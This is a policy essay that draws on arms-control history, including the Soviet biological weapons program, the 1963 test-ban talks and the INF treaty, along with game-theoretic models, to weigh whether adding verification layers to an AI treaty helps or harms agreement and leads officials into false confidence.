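The Soviet Union violated a biological weapons treaty that had no inspections. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and Britain proposed a worldwide ban on such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their country's program.

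The program eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production before a major war, and together could have produced thousands of tons within a year.

Soviet officials justified their biological weapons program partly by claiming that the Americans were cheating too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes briefings at which the KGB told scientists that the American program continued. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had made matters worse by using a double agent to send false reports of a secret American program. Leitenberg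 concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that this deception didn't affect the decision to violate the treaty. Zilinskas gives more weight to general Soviet distrust and to pressure from ambitious scientists and generals. Regular inspections in both countries might have made the claim of American cheating harder to sustain, but might not have swayed people who had other reasons to want the program.

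The ban on biological weapons may even have made the Soviet program harder to find. Zilinskas says officials classified the program more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. American intelligence on it in the 1970s was meager and often of dubious value, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

After Pasechnik's defection in 1989, American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to end its biological weapons program, without success. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Russia then agreed to open its military facilities, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and three of the facilities were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

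A treaty with no checks gives a government no new evidence. With P at zero, the estimate in the earlier calculation stays at 20% however many years pass without a detected violation. The Soviet case is weaker evidence of false confidence than Iraq, because the United States had given up its weapons before the treaty existed and would probably have done so without it. The Soviet promise also had some value, because it gave the American and British governments a legal basis for demanding that the program stop.

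A promise not to run AI models in secret would be similarly hard to check, but including it in a treaty needn't do harm as long as nobody counts it as verified.

### Access that reveals too much

A state may have good reasons to refuse additional inspections, because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains much of why arms control is so rare. A workable deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating without giving the other side too much of a military advantage.

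In their model, a state decides whether to arm in secret. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, it will keep the deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than with the punishment for cheating, and k is what the effort costs. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

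Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10. The state then keeps the deal only if τ, the level of monitoring, is at least 0.33. But monitoring also gives the other side information, and above some level that side gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If that level is 0.25, no amount of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, so there is no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily see them under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them partly because they would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were.

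After 1991 the same problem contributed to a war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. More intrusive checks can produce false suspicion as well as false confidence, and Baker and colleagues' suggestion that parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt carries the same danger.

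Better design can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The treaty signed in 1987 allowed much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Inspectors might have missed some violations, but both governments accepted the risk. Checking a warhead without revealing how it works is harder. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that American and Soviet negotiators had concentrated on missiles and bombers partly because of this difficulty.

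The severity of the problem depends largely on what other secrets an inspection could expose. For AI, the compute layer is probably the easiest to open where civilian companies own the data centers, but it is much harder to open at military sites. Enclaves would help with the evaluation layer. The use layer looks hardest, because logs that would reveal a forbidden attack would also reveal lawful intelligence work. Adding a layer may therefore require more access than the layer is worth, even if the existing layers were fairly easy to accept.

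### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley uses the talks as a warning for AI. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections seemed necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

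Neither number came from seismology alone. Suppose that each year 20 tremors remained unexplained and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 15% chance of reaching the right one, and seven would have a 35% chance. Under the earlier condition for when cheating pays, deterring a state that would lose twice as much from getting caught as it would gain from the test takes a detection probability of at least 33%, so seven visits would be enough but three would not. If the loss were ten times the gain, either number would be enough. The number of visits needed therefore depends on how much the other government would mind getting caught, which is a political judgment.

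The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Critics of layering can reasonably say that the two governments got a treaty only by dropping the part that needed intrusive checks. But both countries then kept testing underground for more than 25 years. The partial ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the development of new weapons.

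Daley also uses Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why technical progress may not settle such arguments. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and called any remaining risk unacceptable, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a secret training run an AI treaty must be able to detect, and predicts "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

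### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley's August 2026 article extends Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, where improving one part of verification can worsen another. For example, regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might show how reliable a country's computing is. Another government could combine this information with satellite images and hiring data to work out when the next model is due. It could also keep the data and reanalyze it in five years with much better AI.

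Suppose a new program finds twice as many hidden training runs in the same power records. The inspected state now has to assume that the records also reveal twice as much about its military projects. It may respond by handing over only monthly totals, which could leave the verifier worse off than before. The cycle of restricted access and rising demands that Daley describes can start this way.

A third layer could make this worse. Compute records alone might show that a data center was busy one night. A rival that also had test results and usage logs might learn which model was running and what it could do. The same combination would help a verifier notice inconsistencies, which is one of the best arguments for layering.

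Daley mainly proposes "filterability", which means a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The sensor at the missile factory did something like this for one simple question. Researchers have tested ways to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley thinks no one has shown that a whole AI treaty could withstand a determined government.

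This account could also attribute a deal's failure to verification when the deal would have failed anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to be open to a bargain before the details of enforcement matter.

### What another layer can add to the bargain

An added layer can also give a government something it wants. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can create terms that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also destroy them.

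Suppose a compute limit is worth 5 units to the United States and costs China 2, while shared safety testing is worth 4 to China and costs the United States 1. China would reject the first measure alone and the United States would reject the second, but the two together leave the United States 4 units better off and China 2. If the deal also includes inspections of military AI that cost each side 5, the total falls to −1 for the United States and −3 for China, so neither would sign. Sebenius also warns that more issues bring complexity and costs of their own, which this example ignores.

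Trades of this kind can reduce the monitoring a treaty needs. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal was possible when S was 10, because the state needed at least 0.33 and could safely accept only 0.25. If a valuable trade raised S to 20 without changing the other numbers, the required level would fall to 0.11, and the two sides could agree.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a more detailed model in which two countries pause AI development and each watches for a secret advance by the other. The pause can hold only while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Monitoring has to improve during the pause because computing power keeps growing, which lets a country that cheats catch up faster. In the main example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries also commit to verified safety research.

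The added obligation helps because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. But halving the cost of monitoring, with no extra obligation, would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost would prevent cooperation from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario, and Gan leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in. They still suggest that negotiators should consider what a layer adds to the bargain as well as how many violations it would catch.

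A treaty with only a compute limit might not be worth much effort to negotiate anyway. Even at the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold margin lasts only about two years, which could be less time than governments need to negotiate and ratify the treaty.

Governments could instead sign a narrow treaty and add layers later, but the record is mixed. The IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol six years after the discoveries in Iraq. The biological weapons convention still has no standing inspection system more than 50 years after it took effect. Daley recounts that negotiations to create one failed partly over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. A clear scandal and an existing inspectorate helped in the nuclear case. An AI treaty might have neither, so an important layer left out at the start might never be added.

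### Saying what a check can't find

Inspectors could partly remedy false confidence, fairly easily, by reporting what each check covers. For example, an inspectorate could announce that it found no forbidden training in 40 declared data centers, but that its checks had only a 10% chance of finding a small model elsewhere. Governments would then have less excuse for treating the first finding as a judgment on the whole treaty.

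The IAEA already limits its conclusions to what its information and access support. It can report that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in some states, but for many others it reports only on declared material. Hogg's answers in 1990 suggest that careful wording may not be enough to prevent false confidence. He repeated the IAEA's limited finding accurately, then a week later expressed confidence in its procedures.

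Publishing the weaknesses of every check would also help cheaters. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could test the checks in private, protect the methods and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Governments would then know roughly how far to trust a clean report, without cheaters learning exactly how to evade the checks.

### How to tell when a layer costs too much

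Nobody has yet tested whether adding a layer to an AI treaty makes officials overconfident. To test this, researchers could have red teams attack a trial system with and without the layer, and ask officials who see only the inspection reports to estimate how many violations the system would catch.

Suppose the layer raises the real detection probability on the easiest route from 0.10 to 0.12, while officials' estimate of it rises from 0.50 to 0.79. If they start with a 20% estimate of cheating, a clean report lowers it to 11% without the layer and to 5% with it. The correct figure with the layer is about 18%. Protection for the power grid is worthwhile when the probability of cheating is above 10%, so the layer does harm by leading officials to forgo protection they would otherwise have bought. If their estimates of detection stayed close to the red teams' results, the objection about false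 confidence would fail for that layer.

After a treaty took effect, researchers could look for the same pattern in budgets. If a government cut its intelligence work on small AI projects after several clean reports on large data centers, it might be making the mistake. But governments cut spending for many reasons, so researchers would also need records of why officials made the decision.

How much an extra layer reduces the chance of agreement is harder to measure. Suppose a compute-only treaty has a 40% chance of being agreed and would be worth 10 units, for an expected value of 4. If adding inspections of military logs cuts the chance to 20%, the larger treaty has to be worth more than 20 units to justify adding them. But if the compute-only treaty would be worth only 3 units because its limit would soon stop working, the larger treaty has to be worth only more than 6.

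Negotiators could get some evidence of whether a proposed layer makes agreement harder by asking each government what it would sign with and without that layer, though they would have to allow for bluffing. The evidence would be more convincing if a government accepted the compute checks, then withdrew access to its chip records once the other side also demanded logs of use. Trials could show whether it had good reason to withdraw. A team with access to all the proposed records could try to work out a secret that the compute records alone don't reveal, such as when a military project began. If the team succeeded, and the extra records barely helped detect violations, negotiators would have a strong case for leaving that layer out until somebody found a way to filter the data.
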